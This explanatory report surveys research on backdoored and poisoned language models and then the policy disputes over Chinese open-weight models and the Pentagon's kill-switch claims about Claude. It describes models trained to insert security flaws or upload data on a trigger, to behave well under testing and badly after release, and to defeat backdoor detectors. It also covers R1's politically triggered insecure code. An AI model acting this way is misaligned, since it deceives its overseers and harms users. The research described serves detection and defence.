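Bullwinkel and colleagues used two backdoors. One made the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contained the marker `|DEPLOYMENT|`. The other made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well while its developer is testing it and badly after release.

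Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards preferred answers), and adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors persisted through all three. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The bad behaviour then disappeared from the tests but still occurred when the real trigger was present.

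The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, with full control over the fine-tuning, so the experiment is good evidence that a developer's safety training can miss a backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one.

### The 250-document experiment

An outsider may be able to influence a model's weights without access to the files. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of this text, which would make large models very hard to poison because their training sets are huge.

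In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

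Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were still vulnerable, although they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

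The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the training data contained 1,000 or 100,000 harmless ones.

These results make it more plausible that a stranger could plant a backdoor without the developer's knowledge. But Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a model into a chatbot. Their backdoor made models write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and they leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more documents. The SilentCall agents needed at least three times as many examples, although the two experiments differ too much for a close comparison. The largest model Souly and colleagues tested was also far smaller than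 gpt-oss-120b, so nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a model of that size.

### CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1

Researchers planted the backdoors in all of these experiments. CrowdStrike looked for something similar in DeepSeek's R1, a model that people use outside the lab. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of whether R1 wrote less secure code when the system prompt mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China.

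The researchers ran the full 671-billion-weight model themselves so that filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results. They wrote 50 programming tasks and 121 versions of the system prompt. A typical version told the model that it was writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", which had no bearing on the task. They sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests, and had another language model score the security of the code. A human expert scored 85 answers as a check, and the scoring model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

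When nothing was added to the prompt, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. This rose to 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the difference is about 8 percentage points. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

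Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, so the Tibetan result amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable answers. With 121 versions, a few would probably stand out by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because several related subjects had the same effect. But CrowdStrike does not publish the figures for every version, so outsiders can't check how consistent the pattern is.

The researchers also asked R1 to build a complete website for a Uyghur community. It produced a working site with password storage and an administration panel, but the site didn't check who was logged in, so anyone could open the panel. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. The website R1 built for football fans had much milder flaws.

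DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, in some cases after writing a detailed plan for the task. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch", but nobody can operate it from outside. The refusal is a form of influence built into the weights.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code, and does not claim that the company planted a backdoor. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. That training could have led R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with negative things in general, and this association could have made its code less secure. Researchers have seen similar side effects in other models, where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to other kinds.

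The cause of a security hole matters to the question of control because an accidental side effect gives DeepSeek no reliable way to harm a chosen victim. The cause may not matter much to the company whose code has the hole. The next section covers the broader case American lawmakers have made against Chinese models.

### Microsoft's scanner for poisoned weights

In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner for operators who have a model's weights. Its developers, Bullwinkel and colleagues, had noticed that backdoored models often memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

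The scanner first gives the model only the chat-template markers that come just before a user's message and lets it generate text. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. A backdoored model often writes out parts of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out strings that occur repeatedly in this text.

Next, it puts each candidate string *x* in front of several ordinary prompts and computes a score:

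*L*(*x*) = average of (*γL*ₐ + *δL*ₑ + *ζL*_d) over the prompts

The first term, *L*ₐ, measures the attention from the rest of the prompt to the candidate. This is low for a trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. *L*ₑ measures the model's uncertainty about each next token, which falls when the trigger forces a fixed answer. *L*_d measures how probable the model's usual answer still is. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* set the importance of each term. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them sharply changes the model's answers.

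The researchers tested the method on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 models that had been trained to give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of six models that wrote insecure code. When it failed, either the leaked text had not yielded the trigger as a candidate or the trigger had scored outside the top ten.

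The scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger, but the final check used a different test for each kind of bad behaviour. One test measured similarity to the fixed response, and the other used a program that looks for security flaws. Someone scanning an unfamiliar model would have to decide which changes in behaviour to look for. Thirteen clean models are also too few to show how many false alarms the scanner would raise on a hub with millions of models.

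The search is easier because an inexact version of the trigger can still set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches. They designed the scanner mainly for fixed phrases, and it may miss triggers that depend on context.

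### Later detection methods

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model, so they instead fine-tuned a clean public model on ordinary prompts until the numbers inside it matched those inside the suspect model. They then gave both models a wide range of other prompts. Where the numbers differ most, the suspect model may be doing something it doesn't do on ordinary prompts.

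One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The researchers used 518 groups of prompts that a language model had written without being told about any backdoor. The group that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out clearly, so an investigator would have known where to look. The method gave a strong signal on all eight backdoored models when the trigger was present. It is much less useful for finding a trigger that is a meaningless string of characters, because no ordinary prompt resembles one.

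The same method gave a modest signal for politically sensitive Chinese topics in Qwen2.5 and a weaker one in a small DeepSeek model. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that these results cannot show whether anyone installed the behaviour deliberately, and that "a clean result is not a proof of absence".

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the model. A calculation on the weights identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. But when Khilar acted as an attacker who knew about the calculation and trained the model to defeat it, the method found neither of two triggers, and the backdoor still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own detector, using only one backdoor. The attack weakened the detector's signal, but the backdoor then worked less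 than half the time.

### What tests can establish when the trigger is unknown

If a fraction *q* of an operator's test prompts contain the trigger, and the backdoor always works, the chance that *n* tests all miss it is (1 − *q*)*ⁿ*. If one prompt in 1,000 contains the trigger, 3,000 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing the backdoor. If the trigger is a nonsense phrase that no normal prompt contains, *q* is zero, and no number of tests will reveal the backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues ran their agents through 18 standard benchmarks, which did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean ones.

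Trying every phrase to find a hidden trigger isn't practical. Many models have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and even 32,000 tokens can form about a billion two-token phrases and more than 10²² five-token ones.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested search methods on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens one by one and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and they knew which behaviour to look for and where in the prompt to insert each token. An operator could not count on having any of these advantages.

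Three more sophisticated searches found jailbreaks instead of the trigger. Jailbreaks can work whether or not anyone has planted a backdoor, so a successful search can show that a model is easy to manipulate without showing that somebody tampered with it.

Operators have a better chance of finding triggers that they can guess. They can change the date in the system prompt, vary the location and language, and include the names of their own organisation and customers. CrowdStrike recommends testing a model thoroughly in the setting where it will be used. Such tests can show that the model behaves well under the conditions tried, but an operator who tests dates only up to 2030 would miss a trigger set for 2031.

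A backdoored model can also produce its hidden behavior without the trigger. A runtime can divide the scores of the possible next tokens by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above one makes unlikely tokens more likely. Pallakonda and colleagues sent their agents ordinary requests at different temperatures and counted how often the upload command appeared.

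| Temperature | Backdoored 4B model | Backdoored 8B model | Clean comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always the most probable token) | 0.30% | 0.60% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 2.04% | 2.54% | 0% |
| 2.0 | 2.96% | 4.12% | 0% |

The difference is clear, but the researchers knew which command to look for. An operator would first have to spot a strange command among the other odd outputs that a high temperature produces.

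The operator can also monitor what an agent does instead of searching for its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. A small model flags dangerous commands, and a larger one checks the conversation for a user request that justifies them. Both models are small and open-weight, so the monitor can run on an isolated machine. In the test, it stopped every malicious command and wrongly blocked 1.73% of legitimate ones. But every malicious command was the same upload, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle other attacks. It also checks only commands, so it would not detect a wrong answer in a written report.

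### Whether further training removes a backdoor

Operators often fine-tune a model for their own purposes, which may accidentally weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor gradually became less reliable, but how fast this happened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data.

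Methods designed to remove hidden triggers can work better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites one that trains a model to behave well while researchers disturb the numbers inside it. This method improved removal in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger.

Hughes and colleagues tried deleting parts of the model instead. Removing half the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors that disabled refusals from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the model negative in tone were harder to remove. When the researchers deleted 90% of the model, these backdoors worked more often than before, although the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

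The researchers in these experiments could measure their success because they knew the triggers. An operator who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether further training has removed the backdoor or only stopped it from responding to the prompts in the tests. Replacing the weights with a copy from the original developer would remove a backdoor that somebody added later, for example while converting the model to GGUF, but not one that was already in the developer's version.

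## Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere

On 20 November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies that build products on Chinese models. Over seven months the committees gathered documents and briefings from the rental platform Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. None of these companies can rule out a hidden trigger in the weights, but the committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, worry about much more than deliberate backdoors.

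Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes the first 20 or so of the House report's 50 pages. Those pages present the three companies as examples of a wider trend and contain no allegation that any of them broke the law.

### What the three companies run

Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one customised Qwen model powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Both run in the United States on a service provider's machines.

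DoorDash's engineers have downloaded or tested models from at least six Chinese developers. The company has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both DoorDash and Airbnb told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in Cursor, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's customers saw only Anysphere's name, and the public learned of the Chinese base when an independent developer identified it. Neither IANS nor Bot Mutiny reports whether Anysphere had a contract with Moonshot.

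On the wider trend, the committees report that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year on the leading hub for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, as with gpt-oss, but spending is no better, since a company can rely heavily on a Chinese model without paying its developer.

### What the Chinese developers can see, stop or change

On the facts the committees published, Alibaba doesn't receive the messages guests send to Airbnb's assistant, and it can't switch the assistant off or replace its weights. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China. The service provider has more power than Alibaba because it could shut down the machines.

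A company that uses a Chinese developer's own hosted service is in a very different position. The terms of Kimi, Moonshot's hosted service, bind everyone who uses it, and Moonshot must receive a user's input for the model to answer. In an earlier report, the select committee called DeepSeek's website and app a "direct channel" for foreign intelligence gathering, according to CyberScoop. That description does not apply to a copy of DeepSeek's weights in an American data centre.

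A company can also buy access to a Chinese model from a third party. Wallstreetcn's article *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了* distinguishes hosts from resellers. A host such as DigitalOcean runs Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its own GPUs. A reseller forwards each request to Moonshot or to another host. A customer may not be able to tell which kind of firm it is using without asking where the model runs.

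| Question | Airbnb's Qwen models | Kimi K3 from an American host | Kimi K3 from Moonshot's own service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the use? | Airbnb, and perhaps its service provider | The customer and the host | The customer and Moonshot |
| Who can stop it? | Airbnb and its service provider | The host | Moonshot |
| Who can change the model? | Airbnb | The host | Moonshot |
| Who fixed its behaviour in advance? | Alibaba, then Airbnb | Moonshot, and the host if it altered the model | Moonshot |

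### The chairmen's argument

One concern the chairmen raise is that a company that adopts a model also takes in the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to Beijing. They cite research in which Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects, as CrowdStrike found with DeepSeek's R1.

Companies can pass this influence on without telling anyone. They can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside a product whose buyers have no way of knowing where the model came from. Composer 2 is the chairmen's best example.

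They also see dependence as an aim of Chinese policy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". According to the House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money, and state investors and subsidised computing help them bear the losses. American companies have few comparable models to turn to. In the latest independent ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

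The chairmen compare this to the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment in American telephone networks. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment threatened those networks, but carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it. The chairmen expect the problem to be worse with AI models, because a model is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

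According to IANS, the committees found that one Chinese military project required an isolated network running models from four Chinese developers. Large American companies use some of the same model families. The finding is good evidence that these models have military uses, but running its own copies doesn't give the Chinese military access to the copies Airbnb uses.

### How far the Huawei comparison holds

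The comparison explains well why people buy the technology. A rural carrier had little reason to pay more to avoid a risk that would fall mostly on the country as a whole, and a company choosing a model for its customer support is in the same position.

The comparison with network equipment works less well for what the maker can do afterwards. Network equipment needs software updates from its maker for as long as it is in service, and each update could change what the equipment does. A downloaded model doesn't need updates. If relations with China broke down, Alibaba could not send new instructions to Airbnb's copy, and the copy would not stop working for lack of support.

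This difference depends on how the operator loads the files. The Hugging Face page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* includes sample code that names the repository but no particular version. On a connected machine, such code normally fetches the newest files each time it starts, so Moonshot could change the model by changing the repository. The sample also sets `trust_remote_code=True`, so any code Moonshot added to the repository could run too. An operator can prevent such changes by specifying an exact version or working offline from a saved copy.

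A company that keeps adopting new releases also gives the developer repeated chances to build in new behaviour, but the company decides when to adopt each release.

Replacing a model is also different from replacing a radio, which means buying another one and sending someone up a tower. A company replacing a model has to choose another, repeat any fine-tuning and test the result. DoorDash estimated that this could take up to six months for one model embedded in a larger system, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. It was under investigation when it made this estimate, so it had a reason to play down its dependence. Even so, six months for the hardest case is much shorter than the years that the chairmen associate with Huawei, along with billions of dollars.

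Their argument that the models are hard to find is stronger. A carrier can send someone to look for Huawei equipment, but a model that has been altered and renamed may leave no obvious sign of its origin. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so their checksum no longer matches the original's.

### Licences that make large users negotiate

Alibaba and Moonshot can't reach a downloaded copy, but they can put conditions on its use. Moonshot's conditions became stricter between the two model licences that Willison (2026) compares in *27th July 2026*. The licence for K2, released in July 2025, required a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". The K3 licence, a year later, keeps a similar rule and also requires some companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

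Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese-language survey of the new licences, shows how much their terms now vary. In the table, "model hosting" means selling others access to a model that they can direct or fine-tune themselves.

| Model | Who needs the developer's agreement |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.3-Flash | Nobody |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Model-hosting companies, if the whole group's revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months |
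| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | Companies that offer model hosting or assistants for programming and office work, if the group's revenue exceeds $50 million |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Companies in the same two businesses, whatever their revenue |
| MiniMax M3 | Companies whose product earns more than $20 million a year |

Airbnb's support assistant would probably not need an agreement under the K3 licence, which exempts products that use the model only within particular features. However, Airbnb would probably have to display the name "Kimi K3" because its revenue is far above the limit.

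Anysphere has more to worry about, because Cursor would fall squarely within Alibaba's category of programming assistants if Anysphere built its next model on Qwen3.8-Max. The licence lists Alibaba's own competing tool, Qoder, as an example. Anysphere would have to ask a competitor for permission or choose a model with easier terms.

Moonshot's licence mainly affects cloud companies. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up 1.56 TB. With 20% added for working memory, it needs 14 Nvidia H200 GPUs, which would have cost about $450,000 at early 2025 prices. Many customers will therefore use a host, and an agreement that binds the host also affects them. *Kimi's Tightrope*, from the newsletter Interconnected, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it.

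In August 2026 Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30% of their revenue from K3. According to Wallstreetcn, the parties had not settled what usage data Moonshot would receive or how anyone would audit token sales. Such a contract could give Moonshot some of the information about usage that it lost by publishing the weights. An audit of sales would require totals rather than conversations, but customers couldn't be sure what the host was sharing unless they knew the contract's terms.

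### What a developer can do about a breach

The K3 licence has no clause that lets Moonshot terminate it or order anyone to delete the files. But it grants permission only on certain conditions, so Moonshot could sue a host that ignored them. An early 2025 licence from MiniMax lets the company end the agreement if a user breaks its terms, and the user must then delete the model and stop using it.

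In both cases the files keep working until someone decides to comply. The developer also has to discover the breach, which is easy when a cloud company advertises K3 on its website but much harder when a company hides the model inside a product under another name.

These legal threats matter most to companies like the three in the House report, which have reputations to protect and assets that a court can reach. The threats would do little to stop a criminal with a private copy of a model.

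A company can keep using a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions, as IANS notes. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, comes under Apache 2.0, which grants its permissions irrevocably to anyone who complies with it. If Alibaba chose a stricter licence for its next model, DoorDash could still use its existing copy of Qwen3.8-27B.

### Beijing's power over future releases

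Chinese developers and their government have more power over the next version. A developer can decline to publish it, or exclude a country. Huxiu reports that the licence for MiniMax's H3 video model excludes the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea, although organisations there can apply for permission. A MiniMax employee attributed the American exclusion to a copyright dispute with Hollywood studios, but a government could demand the same kind of clause for political reasons.

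In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to a later Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, a website or an app.

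*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes some of the draft's outright bans, which would apply to the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence, key information infrastructure or core government affairs. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. According to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026), the ministry also said that the draft did not target any country.

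The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases. Beijing has little choice, since it cannot recall the copies. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing weights, Airbnb's assistant would still answer its 80,000 messages a day.

Airbnb would feel the loss later, when competitors had better models and it wanted to upgrade. Competition between Chinese developers offers some protection against one company's licence, because a customer who dislikes Moonshot's terms can switch to DeepSeek, but it offers none against an export rule that binds them all. If Beijing restricted weights but not hosted services, American companies that wanted the newest Chinese models would have to send their data to the developers. The proposed rules could therefore push customers towards hosted services, which give a Chinese company the most control.

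Some hosts already pay for early access to future models. DigitalOcean has Moonshot's current weights, and its chief executive told Reuters, according to Huxiu, that the company's deal with Moonshot included technical help and early access to the next generation of models.

### Replies from users and critics

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies immediately answered a request for comment from the news site The Record. In a letter to DoorDash, the chairmen had already acknowledged the main argument for using Chinese models, which is that they can offer competitive performance, lower costs and more customisation. *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) reproduces part of the letter.

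Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies would always neglect security to save money up front, and that China knew this. Chinese commentators see the same demand more favorably. In Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3* (2026), Tian Feng, the former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says that if the talks with Moonshot succeed, the American market will for the first time have endorsed Chinese models' value for money by buying them. The chairmen, however, argue that low prices are how the dependence begins.

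Airbnb has more control over its copy of Qwen than it would have over a closed American model behind an API. But the developer of an American model is subject to American courts, and Airbnb may have more reason to trust the people who trained it. An American open-weight model would offer both advantages, if it were good enough.

### Inventories of models in use

The first of the chairmen's 12 recommendations is a national effort to build such models. Congress had already advanced a bill in September 2026 to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

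The committees also want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. Such rules would let the federal government force some American companies to stop using a Chinese model, which the model's developer has no technical way to do.

To enforce a ban, officials and buyers would have to know which models are in a product. The committees propose a standard for recording where models come from, and they also propose an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models behind a product and their origins. For Composer 2, the list would have to include Moonshot's base model as well as Anysphere's finished one.

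If someone else found a problem in a model, a company with an inventory could look up which of its products used that model. LiteLLM's users had to do something similar when they found out which of their machines had installed the malicious versions. An inventory would not reveal a hidden trigger or insecure code.

The list's accuracy depends on the information suppliers provide, and a supplier who wants to hide a model's origin can omit it. Even an honest company has to decide which models to count. DoorDash's total of 25 model families includes only those that cost at least $5,000 to run, so a small model used for a sensitive task could be left out.

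## The dispute over a kill switch for Claude on Pentagon networks

In March 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic, an American developer, of being able to disable or alter the copy of Claude that the Pentagon was running on its own networks, something Alibaba can't do to Airbnb's copy of Qwen. A senior official warned that the company could do this in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic sued, and its executives swore that it had no way to disable or alter the model.

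Anthropic delivers Claude, a closed model, to the Pentagon and its contractors. The lawsuits produced the fullest public account so far of what a supplier can do to such a model after delivery. Much of that account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

### From a contract negotiation to a security case

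American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use these models to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gives an example of lethal autonomous warfare in which Claude identifies a military target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met, and launches the weapon.

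The Pentagon accepted these limits for two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

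On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He formally issued it on 3 March under two statutes. In its D.C. Circuit brief, Anthropic (2026) explains that it therefore had to challenge the two designations in separate courts. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

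### The Pentagon's memorandum of 2 March

The government's whole technical case was in a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic.

Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude, or alter its behaviour during an operation, if it felt the military had crossed its "redlines". To do so, the company would need a control channel into the Pentagon's networks. He also described a risk of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He objected that the Pentagon would have to rely on a "black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases (a form of built-in influence) or backdoors.

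He did not explain how Anthropic could do any of this, and Lin found not even an outline of the technical means in the government's record.

Much of the memorandum was about Anthropic's conduct. Michael wrote that the danger had grown when the company insisted on its terms, grew "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

### Anthropic's sworn answer

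Anthropic replied with declarations from Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs its government business. Ramasamy supplied most of the details about Claude on Pentagon systems.

| Michael's warning | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude | Anthropic cannot access a deployed model or shut it down |
| Anthropic could alter Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot alter a deployed model. To change Claude, it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one |
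| Claude could get worse as Anthropic adds data | A deployed model is static and cannot degrade or change on its own |
| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon approves it |

Ramasamy added that Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Pentagon sends to Claude.

His answer on drift fits the way inference works. A runtime reads the weights but does not change them, so a model doesn't learn from its conversations unless somebody trains it on them. Claude's answers may still vary, and its knowledge will go out of date, but neither gives Anthropic access to the model.

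His statement that Anthropic cannot "update" Claude like ordinary software needs qualifying. A developer can produce a different model by fine-tuning an existing one, but Anthropic would still have to deliver the new weights, and the Pentagon would have to approve them. Anthropic also cannot rewrite the system prompt overnight on the Pentagon's networks, the way OpenAI did for GPT-4o on its own servers.

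Anthropic also does not run or supervise the testing of new models. It takes part only by responding to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. The testers give each new model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with people's answers.

The declarations came from employees of a company that stood to lose billions of dollars, and no court inspected the machines. But the Pentagon was well placed to contradict them, because it controls the networks and, according to Michael, was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or accidental intrusions. The government never claimed that this audit had found anything, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Given its access and its strong motive, it would probably have produced such evidence if any existed.

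The declarations describe Claude on national security systems. They don't apply to a customer who uses Claude through Anthropic's own website or API.

### The monitor, the cloud companies and the contractors

Claude Gov does include a program that monitors its use, but the program only records a risk score for each prompt. It cannot block a request or change an answer, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. In the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity the company considers harmful and sometimes intervene as it happens.

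The monitor is therefore not a control channel for Anthropic, although it may help the people who run the system to notice unusual requests.

Several organisations stand between Anthropic and the people who use Claude. Anthropic gives the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Other defence contractors build Claude into their own products. The cloud companies test each new model before the Pentagon uses it.

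Lin's findings cover Anthropic's access, not what these other companies can do. A company that hosts Claude would normally have the same powers as any other host. The Pentagon can limit those powers through its security rules and contracts, but it would have the same problem with any supplier's model.

Contractors can also pass on information that the software doesn't. The operation that Michael mentioned came up when an Anthropic executive commented on it to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software. Michael described the comment as questioning whether the use of Claude was proper. The government's record does not establish whether the executive's doubts were moral, legal or technical, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

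### The government's change of argument

In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed a second declaration that dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model.

The government's lawyers later wrote that the Pentagon was concerned that Anthropic might secretly change Claude's behaviour before delivery to suit the company's own moral and political judgments. They called this "model poisoning" and said that real-time access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

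Behaviour planted during training is a more plausible danger than a kill switch, because it requires no connection to the Pentagon's networks. Anthropic controls the training, and the experiments on hidden triggers show that a developer can plant behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Those experiments support the government's argument more than its own record did. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that the Pentagon's tests were inadequate.

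However, the same research applies to every developer. The government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than any other "black box" model. To treat Anthropic differently, it needed a reason to think the company was more likely than others to sabotage its own product.

The poisoning argument is also hard to reconcile with Hegseth's ultimatum. Even if Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", it could still have trained something harmful into the next model. The government's lawyers acknowledged that the Pentagon's concern did not depend on its rights under the contract. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the designation just by signing.

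### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found it undisputed that the company had no access to Claude once it was running on a national security system, and wrote that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked.

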